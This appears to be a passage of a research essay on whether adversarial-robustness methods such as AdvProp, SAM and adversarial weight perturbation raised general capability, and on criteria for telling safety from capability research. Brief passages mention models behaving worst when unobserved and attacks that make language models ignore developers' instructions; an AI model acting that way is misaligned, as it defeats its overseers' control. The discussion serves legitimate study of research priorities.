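Double backpropagation usually adds $\lambda\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, the squared length of the gradient, whereas the adversary's term grows with the length itself. Squaring puts more pressure on images where the loss is already steep. A more important difference appears with larger perturbations, where the linear approximation fails. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) cites this failure to explain why double backpropagation, which controls the loss only very close to the training images, can improve generalization but cannot stop adversarial examples.

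This weakness may not matter much for clean accuracy. Lyu, Huang and Liang treated adversarial training as one of a family of gradient penalties in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015). On MNIST, they listed an error of 0.84% for the per-pixel version and 0.78% for the version based on the gradient's ordinary length, which double backpropagation squares. The second figure matches the best result of Goodfellow and colleagues, but Lyu and colleagues were also studying adversarial examples, so their result does not show that researchers outside that field would have run the experiment.

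Better evidence comes from *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), which found that double backpropagation beat strong baselines on small image-recognition tasks. A gradient penalty from research on generating images inspired that work. The paper also reports that people had independently rediscovered double backpropagation several times in the preceding years. So without research on adversarial examples, the field would still have had a little-used 1991 paper on the method and a separate way of rediscovering it by 2017. About three years is a reasonable upper estimate of the delay for this kind of regularization.

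### Using the adversary without wanting a defence

Some researchers used adversarial training without aiming to defend against attacks. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) perturbs the signals inside a network. Its stated focus is performance on test data, whereas earlier adversarial training had focused on robustness. It built on the work of Szegedy and Goodfellow, so it is a clear case of one line of research supplying a tool to another.

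The most influential such method was *virtual adversarial training*, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015. It penalizes changes in the network's own prediction, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues built on Goodfellow and colleagues' method, aiming for smoother predictions and better generalization.

In 2018, Avital Oliver and colleagues at Google ran an unusually fair test of virtual adversarial training. They gave one network 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, treated the rest as unlabelled, and tuned each method equally. The error was 20.3% with the labelled images alone, 15.9% with Mean Teacher, which trains the network to make similar predictions under random changes, and 13.9% with virtual adversarial training. This two-point advantage over a well-tuned substitute is the best evidence that adversarially perturbing inputs gave a gain that mainstream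 methods did not already offer. But in May 2019, MixMatch, which combines unlabelled data with mixup, reduced the error to about 6%, against about 11% for virtual adversarial training in the same code.

In text, an adversary cannot change a word slightly, so researchers perturb its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Miyato, Andrew Dai and Goodfellow used this method in 2016 to reduce the error in judging whether film reviews were positive from 7.4% to 5.9%. They presented it purely as regularization, since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no real word, so an attacker could not type it. A mainstream network from the same year nearly matched their result, with an error of 5.94% against their 5.91%.

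Two methods from 2019 applied the idea to large pretrained language models. FreeLB takes several adversarial steps in the embeddings and trains on the gradients from all of them. It raised the average score of BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the newer and larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. SMART penalizes changes in the prediction, much like virtual adversarial training, and also keeps the weights from moving too far in one step. It was designed to prevent overfitting when a large model learns from a small dataset. FreeLB did improve general capability, but switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa added about ten points in the same results, and FreeLB helped the stronger model less.

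### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the gain to full-size ImageNet classifiers. Its method, AdvProp, uses adversarial images as extra training data to prevent overfitting. The method depends on a change to *batch normalization*, a standard network layer. For each signal inside the network, this layer subtracts the signal's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training.

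Mixing clean and adversarial images upsets the statistics. Suppose a signal averages 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch the average is 3, which fits neither kind, and the network would carry that figure into a test that contains only clean images. AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of batch-normalization layers and shares all the other weights. In each training step, it attacks the clean images using the auxiliary set, passes the clean images through the main set and the adversarial copies through the auxiliary set, and minimizes the sum of the two losses:

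$$\ell_{\text{main}}(x, y) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta, y).$$

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed.

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong classifier of the time, by 0.7 points, to 85.2%. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5%, the best result then available without extra data. But two months earlier, Cubuk and colleagues had reported 85.0% for EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment. The publicly released version scored 84.7%, according to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020). AdvProp's advantage over RandAugment on EfficientNet-B7 was therefore 0.2 to 0.5 points.

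In the same month as AdvProp, another Google team published Noisy Student. It trains a teacher network on labelled images, uses the teacher to label a much larger collection, and then trains a student of equal or greater size on both. Augmentation and dropout make the student's task harder. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

| Training | Network | Parameters | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy |
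|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | EfficientNet-B7 | 66 million | none | 84.7–85.0% |
| AdvProp | EfficientNet-B7 | 66 million | none | 85.2% |
| AdvProp | EfficientNet-B8 | 88 million | none | 85.5% |
| Noisy Student | EfficientNet-B7 | 66 million | 300 million | 86.9% |
| Noisy Student | EfficientNet-L2 | 480 million | 300 million | 88.2% |

Noisy Student gained much more than AdvProp, but it needed a private collection of 300 million images and far more computing power. It was a strong substitute for Google, but a university laboratory with only ImageNet could not have used it in this form. AdvProp also requires a lot of computation. With a five-step attack, each batch needs seven gradient computations instead of one, five to find the perturbation and one each on the clean and adversarial images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tested AdvProp with the same total computation as plain training.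 This allowed only 15 passes through the data, and accuracy fell to 66.8%.

AdvProp's origin in robustness research is unusually easy to trace. In June 2019, its first author, Cihang Xie, published a study of adversarial training on ImageNet with Alan Yuille. They found that using separate batch normalization for clean and adversarial images made networks much more robust. Five months later, AdvProp used the same technique to improve accuracy on clean images by training on adversarial ones as well. Someone who had never trained a network to resist attacks would have had little reason to invent the technique.

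Even so, the record depended on AdvProp only briefly. Foret and colleagues list a March 2020 result of 85.8% without extra data, from a team that combined automatic augmentation with training on another network's predictions. If nothing had replaced AdvProp's 0.7-point gain during the four months before that result, the loss would have been about $0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.23$ point-years. With RandAugment as the substitute, the loss would have been 0.07 to 0.17 point-years. These estimates assume that AdvProp adds nothing when combined with the newer techniques, which cannot be determined from the published records.

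### The usual cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training for defence normally makes a network less accurate on clean images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang compared five versions of it on CIFAR-10, two of which used extra data. Clean accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 89.7%, while plain training of a similar Wide-ResNet gives about 96%.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues offered an explanation in 2018 for why adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and 900 weak clues, each of which averages 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer but varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so it points to the correct answer about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every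 clue by 0.2 reverses the weak ones, and a classifier that uses their average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained against this adversary has to rely on the strong clue, so its clean accuracy falls to 95%.

On this account, the size of the perturbation and the purpose of training both matter. AdvProp keeps clean images and their statistics separate, so the network can still use weak clues in them, whereas defensive training tries to remove the network's dependence on such clues. But small perturbations do not guarantee a gain. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues found in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) that adversarial training did not improve generalization.

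Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside claimed in 2022 that almost no paper on adversarial robustness improves accuracy, and this holds up well as a claim about the number of papers. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes AdvProp as unusual because it aims at higher accuracy on clean images, and mentions a few other cases, including one that combines images with text. Most of these exceptions aimed to improve generalization with a tool from robustness research, so whether they contradict the claim depends partly on whether they count as robustness papers.

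### Perturbing the weights

An adversary can also attack the weights. Instead of asking how badly the network does on the worst nearby image, one asks how badly it does on the whole batch with the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho} L(w+v).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $v$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ caps its size. This favours *flat minima*, places where the loss is low and stays low if the weights move a little. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 2. Plain training prefers the first. With $\rho = 0.05$, the worst nearby losses are

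$$0.10 + \tfrac12(100)(0.05)^2 = 0.225 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.12 + \tfrac12(2)(0.05)^2 = 0.1225,$$

so the min-max objective prefers the second.

Foret and colleagues called their method *sharpness-aware minimization*, or SAM. Each update has two steps. The first climbs a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and the second computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

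$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat v),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For the loss $\tfrac12(3w_1^2+4w_2^2)$ at $w = (1,1)$, the gradient is $(3,4)$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the first step moves to $(1.03, 1.04)$, where the gradient is $(3.09, 4.16)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the new weights are $(0.691, 0.584)$, compared with $(0.7, 0.6)$ for plain training. The correction is larger in the more sharply curved direction.

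The first-order argument for inputs also applies to weights. The worst small change to the weights adds approximately $\rho\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert$ to the loss, so SAM resembles a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) studies that penalty directly and computes it with either one additional gradient or a version of Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation.

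SAM needs two gradient computations per update, so for a fair comparison, plain training should get twice as many passes through the data. In this table of ImageNet accuracy, each SAM result follows the plain-training result that used about the same compute.

| Network | Plain, 200 passes | SAM, 100 passes | Plain, 400 passes | SAM, 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.7% | 77.5% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
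| ResNet-101 | 79.1% | 79.8% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.7% | 80.8% | 79.1% | 81.5% |

SAM did better than plain training in every case except the smallest network on the smaller budget, where it was slightly worse. With 200 passes of SAM, it beat the best plain run by 0.9 points for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for ResNet-152. SAM also helped when both runs used AutoAugment, a strong form of augmentation, reducing a Wide-ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 from 16.1% to 12.8%.

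*Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2020) proposed the same objective in the same month, under the name AMP. Its experiments compare perturbed inputs and perturbed weights on one network, a small ResNet. The table gives test errors on clean images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
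| plain | 2.95% | 5.02% | 24.31% |
| adversarial inputs | 2.77% | 4.99% | 25.23% |
| mixup | 2.74% | 4.09% | 21.78% |
| random changes to weights | 2.93% | 4.97% | 24.28% |
| adversarial changes to weights | 2.30% | 3.97% | 21.51% |

Training on adversarial inputs helped a little on house numbers and hurt on CIFAR-100, even though no pixel value changed by more than 1/255 of its range. Adversarial changes to the weights (AMP) helped on all three datasets, while random changes did almost nothing, so the gain depended on searching for the worst case. But Mixup came close to AMP on both CIFAR datasets, and beat it on CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG16.

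### Four groups and an older idea

Wu and colleagues had used the same search over weights in April 2020, six months before SAM and AMP, but to improve adversarial training. Networks trained on adversarial images overfit badly. In one experiment, a network resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images. They therefore perturbed the images and the weights together, a method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

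| Version of adversarial training | Clean accuracy | With AWP | Accuracy under strong attack | With AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| pretraining on extra data | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST, with extra unlabelled data | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

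AWP improved robustness in all five cases. Clean accuracy rose in three and fell in two, for an average drop of about 0.1 points, and remained far below the clean accuracy of plain training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's benefit mainly to less overfitting on adversarial images. Readers of the AWP paper could have guessed that the method would also reduce overfitting on clean images, but the paper does not report that gain.

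Wu and colleagues took the idea of flatness from generalization research. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* that weights in a flat region need less precision, so the network can be described in fewer bits. By a principle from information theory, a simpler description should mean better generalization. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharp minima and poor generalization. In an appendix, they wrote down the same min-max objective as a natural remedy, but they did not use it because they thought each step would require solving an enormous optimization problem.

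| Work | Date | Main aim | Close relatives it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | September 2016 | generalization | robust optimization, adversarial training |
| Wu and colleagues (AWP) | April 2020 | resisting adversarial images | flat minima |
| Sun and colleagues | June 2020 | exposing weaknesses to corrupted weights | – |
| Foret and colleagues (SAM) | October 2020 | generalization | flat minima, Sun and colleagues |
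| Zheng and colleagues (AMP) | October 2020 | generalization | flat minima, AWP, SAM |

Foret and colleagues cited neither AWP nor Goodfellow and colleagues. They derived SAM from a bound on the loss on new data. With high probability, that loss is at most the worst training loss near the chosen weights plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. One member of the team, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-written a 2017 study of generalization that Wu and colleagues used for their own bound. Foret and colleagues called the work of Xu Sun and colleagues on corrupted weights "perhaps closest to ours" but described it as concurrent. They also thanked two researchers known for work on robustness, Sven Gowal and Justin Gilmer, for help with replicating a network and measuring curvature. The team was clearly in contact with robustness researchers, but nothing in the paper suggests that SAM came from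 them.

Zheng and colleagues cited AWP as a similar technique and said that Foret and colleagues had discovered SAM independently. AWP may therefore have influenced AMP, but probably not SAM.

The best argument that robustness research contributed is the four-year gap between Keskar and colleagues' paper and Foret and colleagues' paper. Keskar and colleagues lacked a fast way to approximate the worst case for weights, though Goodfellow and colleagues had published one for inputs in 2014. Years of research on attacks may have made a single gradient step seem an obvious thing to try. But Keskar and colleagues cited the 2014 paper, tried adversarial training themselves and still thought the weight version required too much computation. Foret and colleagues derived the step from a standard result about dual norms.

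### How much the field would have lacked

For inputs, robustness research deserves credit for a real but modest gain. Double backpropagation was another way to get the early results on digits, and dropout had already matched them. Virtual adversarial training had a two-point lead when labels were scarce, until mixup-based methods overtook it. FreeLB added between 0.3 and 1.1 points on language tests, and AdvProp added a few tenths of a point on ImageNet beyond the best mainstream augmentation. Without any research on adversarial examples, these methods would probably have arrived years later or never, but the loss in accuracy would have been much smaller than those delays suggest, because other techniques were improving quickly. The loss would have been smaller still if researchers had studied adversarial examples without wanting to defend systems, since Szegedy, Goodfellow and Miyato had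 other reasons for their work. AdvProp is the main exception, because its separate normalization came from an attempt to make networks robust.

Perturbing weights produced a larger gain than perturbing inputs, but the case for crediting robustness research is weaker. SAM and AMP came out in the same month, both from people who wanted better generalization, so removing AWP would probably have delayed nothing. Some of the gain was also available through other methods. In 2018, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues proposed averaging the weights from different points in training to find wider minima, which raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 0.8 points with little extra computation. Still, even a small chance that research on adversarial examples had a hidden influence on SAM matters. If there is a 10% chance that SAM would have taken two more years without that research, and SAM added 1.5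 points, the expected loss is $0.1 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$ point-years, slightly more than the upper estimate for AdvProp.

Researchers are still working on SAM. Zhanpeng Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that using it only for the last few passes through the data gives nearly the full benefit and avoids most of the extra computation. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful and effective implementation. But like augmentation, these methods should help less when the dataset is so large that the model sees most of it only once. The technical reports for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models released in 2024, describe training with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and do not mention SAM.

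## Whether motive, effect or type of problem should define spillover

AdvProp grew out of work on making networks resist attacks, but it was designed to raise accuracy on clean images. Anyone adding up the capability gains from robustness research has to decide whether to include its gain of a few tenths of a percentage point. More dates or better experiments would not settle that, because it depends on how spillover is defined.

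The hard part of defining spillover is deciding which research a gain has to come from. If any work presented as safety or robustness research qualifies, authors can change whether a gain counts by rewriting their introductions. People have suggested four other criteria: the researchers' motive, the technique's effect, the type of problem, and whether anyone would have done the work for ordinary rewards such as money and prestige. Most of these come from a related debate about how to tell safety research from capability research.

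### The researchers' motive

Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) discusses how to separate capability research from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One commenter on the post preferred to count work as alignment research if the researcher's main goal is to work out how to align AI, and as capability research if the main goal is to make AI more capable. The commenter argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects, and less subjective, because people usually state them. Researchers can judge their own motives even more easily, and the commenter mainly wanted to advise them. The commenter thought fewer people should spend their days designing training runs for very powerful AI, and more should work out whether such an AI would be aligned.

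*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a broader definition of this kind, under which AI safety includes any project "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI systems. The paper argues that safety researchers may accept this definition when they think about the term, but do not follow it in practice. The definition would cover AugMix, whose authors wanted reliable classifiers for safety-critical uses, while the commenter's narrower rule would exclude it. The broader definition also depends on a project's aim, which the paper normally states, so a reader can apply it without knowing the author's motives.

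Ngo replied to the commenter with cases of mixed motives. Somebody may study neural networks only to understand them, which the commenter was willing to call basic science. Somebody else may train one of the world's most capable models so that safety researchers can study it, and Ngo suspected that some staff at the AI company Anthropic see their work this way. The rule would classify training the model for that reason as alignment research.

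Ngo's other example was Chris Olah, a well-known researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Ngo had talked to Olah and was confident that Olah cares about alignment, but could not tell whether that accounts for 10% or 90% of his motivation. A stranger reading Olah's papers would know even less, and might have to find out how close he is to the AI safety community. Ngo feared that such a rule would favour an in-group and steer grants to people who express the right beliefs. The commenter defended the rule but answered that grantmakers should judge whether a proposal looks useful, not what its author intends.

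Silva and Oduro (2026) provide some evidence on how easily readers can judge motives from papers. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people, they used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. The first step picked out papers whose main focus was AI safety or AI ethics. The second rated whether that concern was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. Another language model then repeated both steps on samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.89 for picking out the papers, but only 0.46 for deciding whether the concern was more than a side note.

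The second decision was harder because the obviously irrelevant papers had already been removed. When the two models disagreed on this decision, one of the researchers sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases, so its ratings were useful. Still, a paper's subject seems easier to recognize than the strength of its motive. Researchers can also leave motives out of their abstracts, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did with existential risk in 2021.

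A sincere safety motive also doesn't limit how much a project adds to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate research teams who argue that, because their motives are the purest, they must build powerful AI before anyone else. They reply that such a team probably could not keep a large lead over the whole field, and might reduce risk more by putting the resources into safety research. Few people who complain about robustness papers have this kind of work in mind, but if motive defined spillover, everything the team added to capability would count as spillover from safety research. That could easily exceed every gain from augmentation and adversarial training.

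### The technique's effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika judge whether a gain is a "capabilities externality" by its effect on the model. If a method that raises a safety score also makes the network more capable in general, they advise researchers to report the capability gain, whether or not the researchers wanted it.

The word "spillover" comes from economics, where it refers to an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. A beekeeper who wants only honey also pollinates the neighbour's apple trees, and the extra apples are an externality whatever the beekeeper intended. The economic meaning excludes effects that somebody pays for, so if the neighbour rents the hives, pollination is a service. By that standard, AdvProp's accuracy gain was hardly an externality, because AdvProp aimed for it and got credit for it. AugMix is a better fit, since clean accuracy was not its main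 aim.

Defining spillover by effect means no one has to guess at motives. It also covers safety goals that include a capability. For example, a model can become more truthful simply by knowing more, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working instead on honesty and on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Ngo gives three reasons not to classify research by its effects. The first is that effects are hard to predict. Training language models on human feedback made them more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks. Methods for supervising AI can catch misbehaviour but also improve training data. In one study, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. In robustness research, a funder in June 2019 could hardly have known that a study of defences on ImageNet would lead to AdvProp within five months.

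Ngo also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder they think alignment is, the more of the existing research they consider useless or harmful. A single method may reduce some risks and increase others. For example, better supervision makes an AI less likely to learn the wrong goal from faulty feedback, but it also makes AI more profitable, which could bring other dangers sooner.

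These problems are serious for somebody choosing what to work on next, but much less so for a historian, who can wait to see the effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika also do not need agreement on whether capability is good or bad, because they want researchers to report increases in capability without assuming they are harmful.

Ngo's remaining objection is a bigger problem for using the history of image classifiers as evidence. Ngo thinks people worried about very general AI should count most machine learning research as neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to help much elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept ImageNet accuracy as an indicator of general capability. Whether an ImageNet gain reflects general capability probably depends on the technique. AugMix relies on rotations, colour changes and other edits to pictures, so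 it has little direct use outside vision. SAM perturbs weights, which every neural network has, so a gain on ImageNet could carry over to other tasks.

Measuring an effect also doesn't establish which research deserves the credit. AutoAugment and AugMix raised ImageNet accuracy by similar amounts, and those figures give no basis for calling one gain spillover and the other ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this difficulty by describing a researcher who pursues a safety goal, but identifying a safety goal again requires looking at either the motive or the type of problem.

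### Capability research that made models more robust

The need for a second criterion is clearest when work aimed at capabilities improves robustness as a side effect. Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before training it for the task at hand. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting parts of it from other parts. Researchers developed these methods mainly to get more accurate models from fewer labelled examples. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, both also improved robustness and helped with monitoring, which includes detecting unfamiliar inputs.

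In the experiments with adversarial weight perturbation, the network with pretraining did better than the standard one both under attack and on clean images, although other differences between the two may explain part of the gap. Much of AugMix's improvement on corrupted images came from image edits that an automatic augmentation search had selected for accuracy.

Anyone who attributes AugMix's gains in clean accuracy to robustness research should also attribute pretraining's gains in robustness to capability research. Judged by motive, pretraining is clearly capability research with a safety benefit. Its effects alone don't support that description, because pretraining improved both accuracy and robustness, and the measurements don't show which was the purpose.

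In the reverse case, Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Companies had strong reasons to adopt pretraining for its accuracy, so the robustness that came with it belongs to the default, and a safety researcher who only switches to a pretrained network has contributed little. More speculatively, they suggest that an AI that understands the world better might cause fewer accidents, and one that plans further ahead might avoid irreversible actions. The same changes would also make both systems more capable.

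### The type of problem

Ngo's own proposal is to classify research by what it studies. Most machine learning research aims to raise average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally, ordinary software engineers would build secure systems as a matter of course, but in practice security takes different skills and usually suffers unless it is a team's main priority.

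Ngo also favours research that explains how networks work, especially if it studies the processes inside them as well as their behaviour. When a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, Ngo argues, it becomes difficult to predict what it will do next without understanding what goes on inside. Putting the two preferences together gives a grid, here with some of Ngo's technical terms in plainer words:

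| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | making models bigger | training on human feedback | adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | how optimization works | supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | keeping AI from doing harm even if it tries to |
| Science of cognition | finding familiar concepts inside a network | reverse-engineering a network's computations | mathematical theory of agents |

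Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of a chart and capability research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. Adversarial robustness is in the top right corner, about equally far from both, because it deals with the worst case but Ngo regards its best defences as "fairly hacky and unprincipled". Ngo calls each field's exact placement subjective and expects it to change, since attacks that once fooled image classifiers now make language models ignore their developers' instructions.

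Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a similar distinction based on the evidence each kind of research needs. Ordinary AI research has to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it will not do something, even under pressure. For safety research, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails may therefore be more informative than the 99.9% that it passes. Navaie treats this distinction as separate from the choice between average and worst cases, because a study can look for hazards and still report only an average.

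Adversarial robustness is usually measured as the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a worst-case attack, which fits Ngo's idea of worst-case research. SAM and AdvProp fit it less well. SAM searches for the most harmful change to a network's weights and AdvProp for the most harmful change to an image's pixels, but both do so only to raise average accuracy. The criterion therefore works only if "worst case" refers to the failures that researchers want to prevent and not to the mathematics of their method. That brings it closer to motive than it first appears, although readers can usually find the relevant aim in the paper.

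AugMix is harder to classify. ImageNet-C measures average error over many types of corruption, so one could call it an average-case test on more difficult images. A later review of *Defining alignment research* objects more generally that it is unclear which situations the average covers. The reviewer would instead separate robust methods, which people need when even one failure is unacceptable, from fragile ones, which they can keep correcting after each failure. AugMix is fragile in this sense, since a ResNet-50 trained with it still made about two-thirds as many errors on corrupted images as the much older AlexNet.

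Applied strictly, the criterion might exclude much of alignment research too. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found only four that reported worst-case or adversarial results. With ten papers and one coder, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Alignment and capabilities* uses an even stricter rule, counting only methods that keep working after AI has become much more capable than people. None of the image-classifier techniques would obviously qualify, so their gains could not be spillover from alignment research. But nobody can yet test which methods will keep working, so the rule depends on the kind of prediction that Ngo wanted to avoid.

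Researchers also disagree about which problems belong to safety. *The problem with the word alignment* describes a culture clash over work that makes AI carry out its tasks reliably. Many mainstream researchers call this alignment, while people at the core of the AI risk community reject it as "safety-washed capabilities research". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) associates safety with non-adversarial environments. AugMix could then count as safety research, but defences against human attackers would count as security. By contrast, Silva and Oduro counted 127 papers on adversarial robustness as safety research, but put the robustness of narrow or deployed models, which would include AugMix, in a separate class.

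Some definitions of safety research are so broad that it becomes hard to say what counts as spillover. One of the main groups of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of AI safety dealt with robustness to noise, generalization and accuracy together. If raising accuracy is itself safety research, it makes little sense to call higher accuracy a side effect.

### Neglect

TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a test that does not depend on distinguishing alignment from capability. To pass, research must have some chance of reducing existential risk from AI, after accounting for the danger that it speeds up AI harmfully. Outside forces such as the market, governments and social status in Silicon Valley must also not already reward it enough. Profitable work can still pass if the profit is too small to get enough of it done.

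To apply this test, one has to imagine what researchers would do if nobody had prosocial motives, much as estimating a delay requires imagining history without the robustness motive. Hendrycks and Mazeika list some signs that people will neglect a problem: it does not fit companies' short-term incentives, most researchers lack the skills for it, it concerns rare or distant events, or they do not consider it respectable.

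But neglect can change quickly. Research on adversarial examples was a small field in 2013, but so many papers have appeared since then that academic rewards must have been ample for much of that time. Companies now have commercial reasons to stop people from tricking their language models. The same defence might therefore pass the test one year and fail it a few years later. The word "enough" also brings back the disagreement about effects, because people who expect a catastrophe will want much more safety research than people who do not.

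If the test is used to define spillover, spillover will look rare partly because of the definition. Companies are likely to fund any method they expect to raise accuracy, so a project is less likely to pass the test when its capability gain is obvious in advance. Most of the gains that still count as spillover will therefore be surprises.

### Four techniques under the four criteria

The table shows, for each of four techniques, whether its gain in clean accuracy would count as spillover from safety or robustness research under each criterion.

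| Technique | Motive | Effect alone | Type of problem | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | yes, if reliability counts as a safety motive | yes, 1.5 points over plain training | doubtful: average error on damaged images | doubtful: makers of cars and cameras also want this |
| AdvProp | no: clean accuracy | yes, 0.7 points | no: a worst-case search to raise average accuracy | no: accuracy records bring prestige |
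| SAM | no: generalization | yes, 0.9 to 1.8 points at the larger training budget | no: a worst-case search to raise average accuracy | no: better generalization has a market |
| Pretraining | no: more accuracy from fewer labels | yes | no: average accuracy | no: companies want it |

Defining spillover by effect counts every technique in the table, including pretraining, which nobody would attribute to robustness research. The other criteria exclude everything except AugMix, and two of them don't clearly include it. AugMix probably also made the least difference to clean accuracy.

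AdvProp looks like spillover because it developed from work on defences, but none of the four criteria covers a method's origins. Judged by origins, AdvProp counts as spillover even though it was meant to improve accuracy. SAM probably does not count, because it came from research on generalization, and pretraining does not count either. AugMix counts in part, mainly because of its consistency loss.

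The choice of definition changes the historical total less than the heated argument over it suggests. If only AugMix counts, the loss of clean accuracy is close to zero. Including AdvProp adds roughly 0.1 to 0.2 point-years. SAM would add 0.3, but that figure depends on an invented probability.

### Judging people, adding up the past and funding research

People use the label "spillover" for at least three purposes, and no single criterion works for all of them. TW123 suspected that arguments about alignment and capability are often about whether somebody is a good person for doing the research. Motive and what the person could have foreseen both matter to that judgment. In June 2019, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille were studying a form of training that usually lowers clean accuracy, and it would be unfair to hold the study against them because part of it later helped to raise accuracy. Judging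 them by effect would do that. Judging them by whether the problem was neglected would be no fairer, since work is no less admirable because a company would also have paid for it.

An estimate of past spillover can leave out motives. It needs to measure how much capability rose, and how much of that rise would have been missing or late without robustness research. This test combines a method's effect with its origins in robustness research, and allows for other work that could have produced the same gain. It treats AdvProp and AugMix alike, even though the two papers had different aims.

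A funder has to decide before anyone knows a project's effects, and funding makes little difference to work that a company would have paid for anyway. Neglect is therefore the most useful criterion for a funder, but a neglected project can still do harm, so the funder also needs to forecast the project's effects. Where there is no track record, the type of problem is a reasonable guide, since work on rare failures is less likely to raise average performance than work aimed at raising it. The forecast should count for less as results come in.

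A funder who only sorts projects into safety and capability will miss any spillover between them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how computing power should be divided among capability research, safety research and customers. Its reference case gives them 50%, 5% and 45%, and it assumes that computing power spent on safety does not advance the frontier, so spillover is zero by definition. If a fifth of the safety share instead did as much for capability as ordinary capability research, the effect would be like raising the capability share from 50% to 51%, a 2% increase in effective resources. To weigh that increase against the improvement in safety, a funder would have to measure both.

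## Measuring a technique's effect on capability and on safety

A network that becomes more accurate on ordinary photographs usually becomes more accurate on blurred ones too, so a higher score on a safety test may only mean that the model is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring a technique's effect on both safety and capability, and comparing the result with the existing trend between them.

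### Moving along the trend or above it

In this procedure, researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack. They then measure how much it changes a metric correlated with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. If safety improved by more than the change in capability would normally bring, the method has made *differential safety progress*. More cautious researchers can also check that capability hardly changed.

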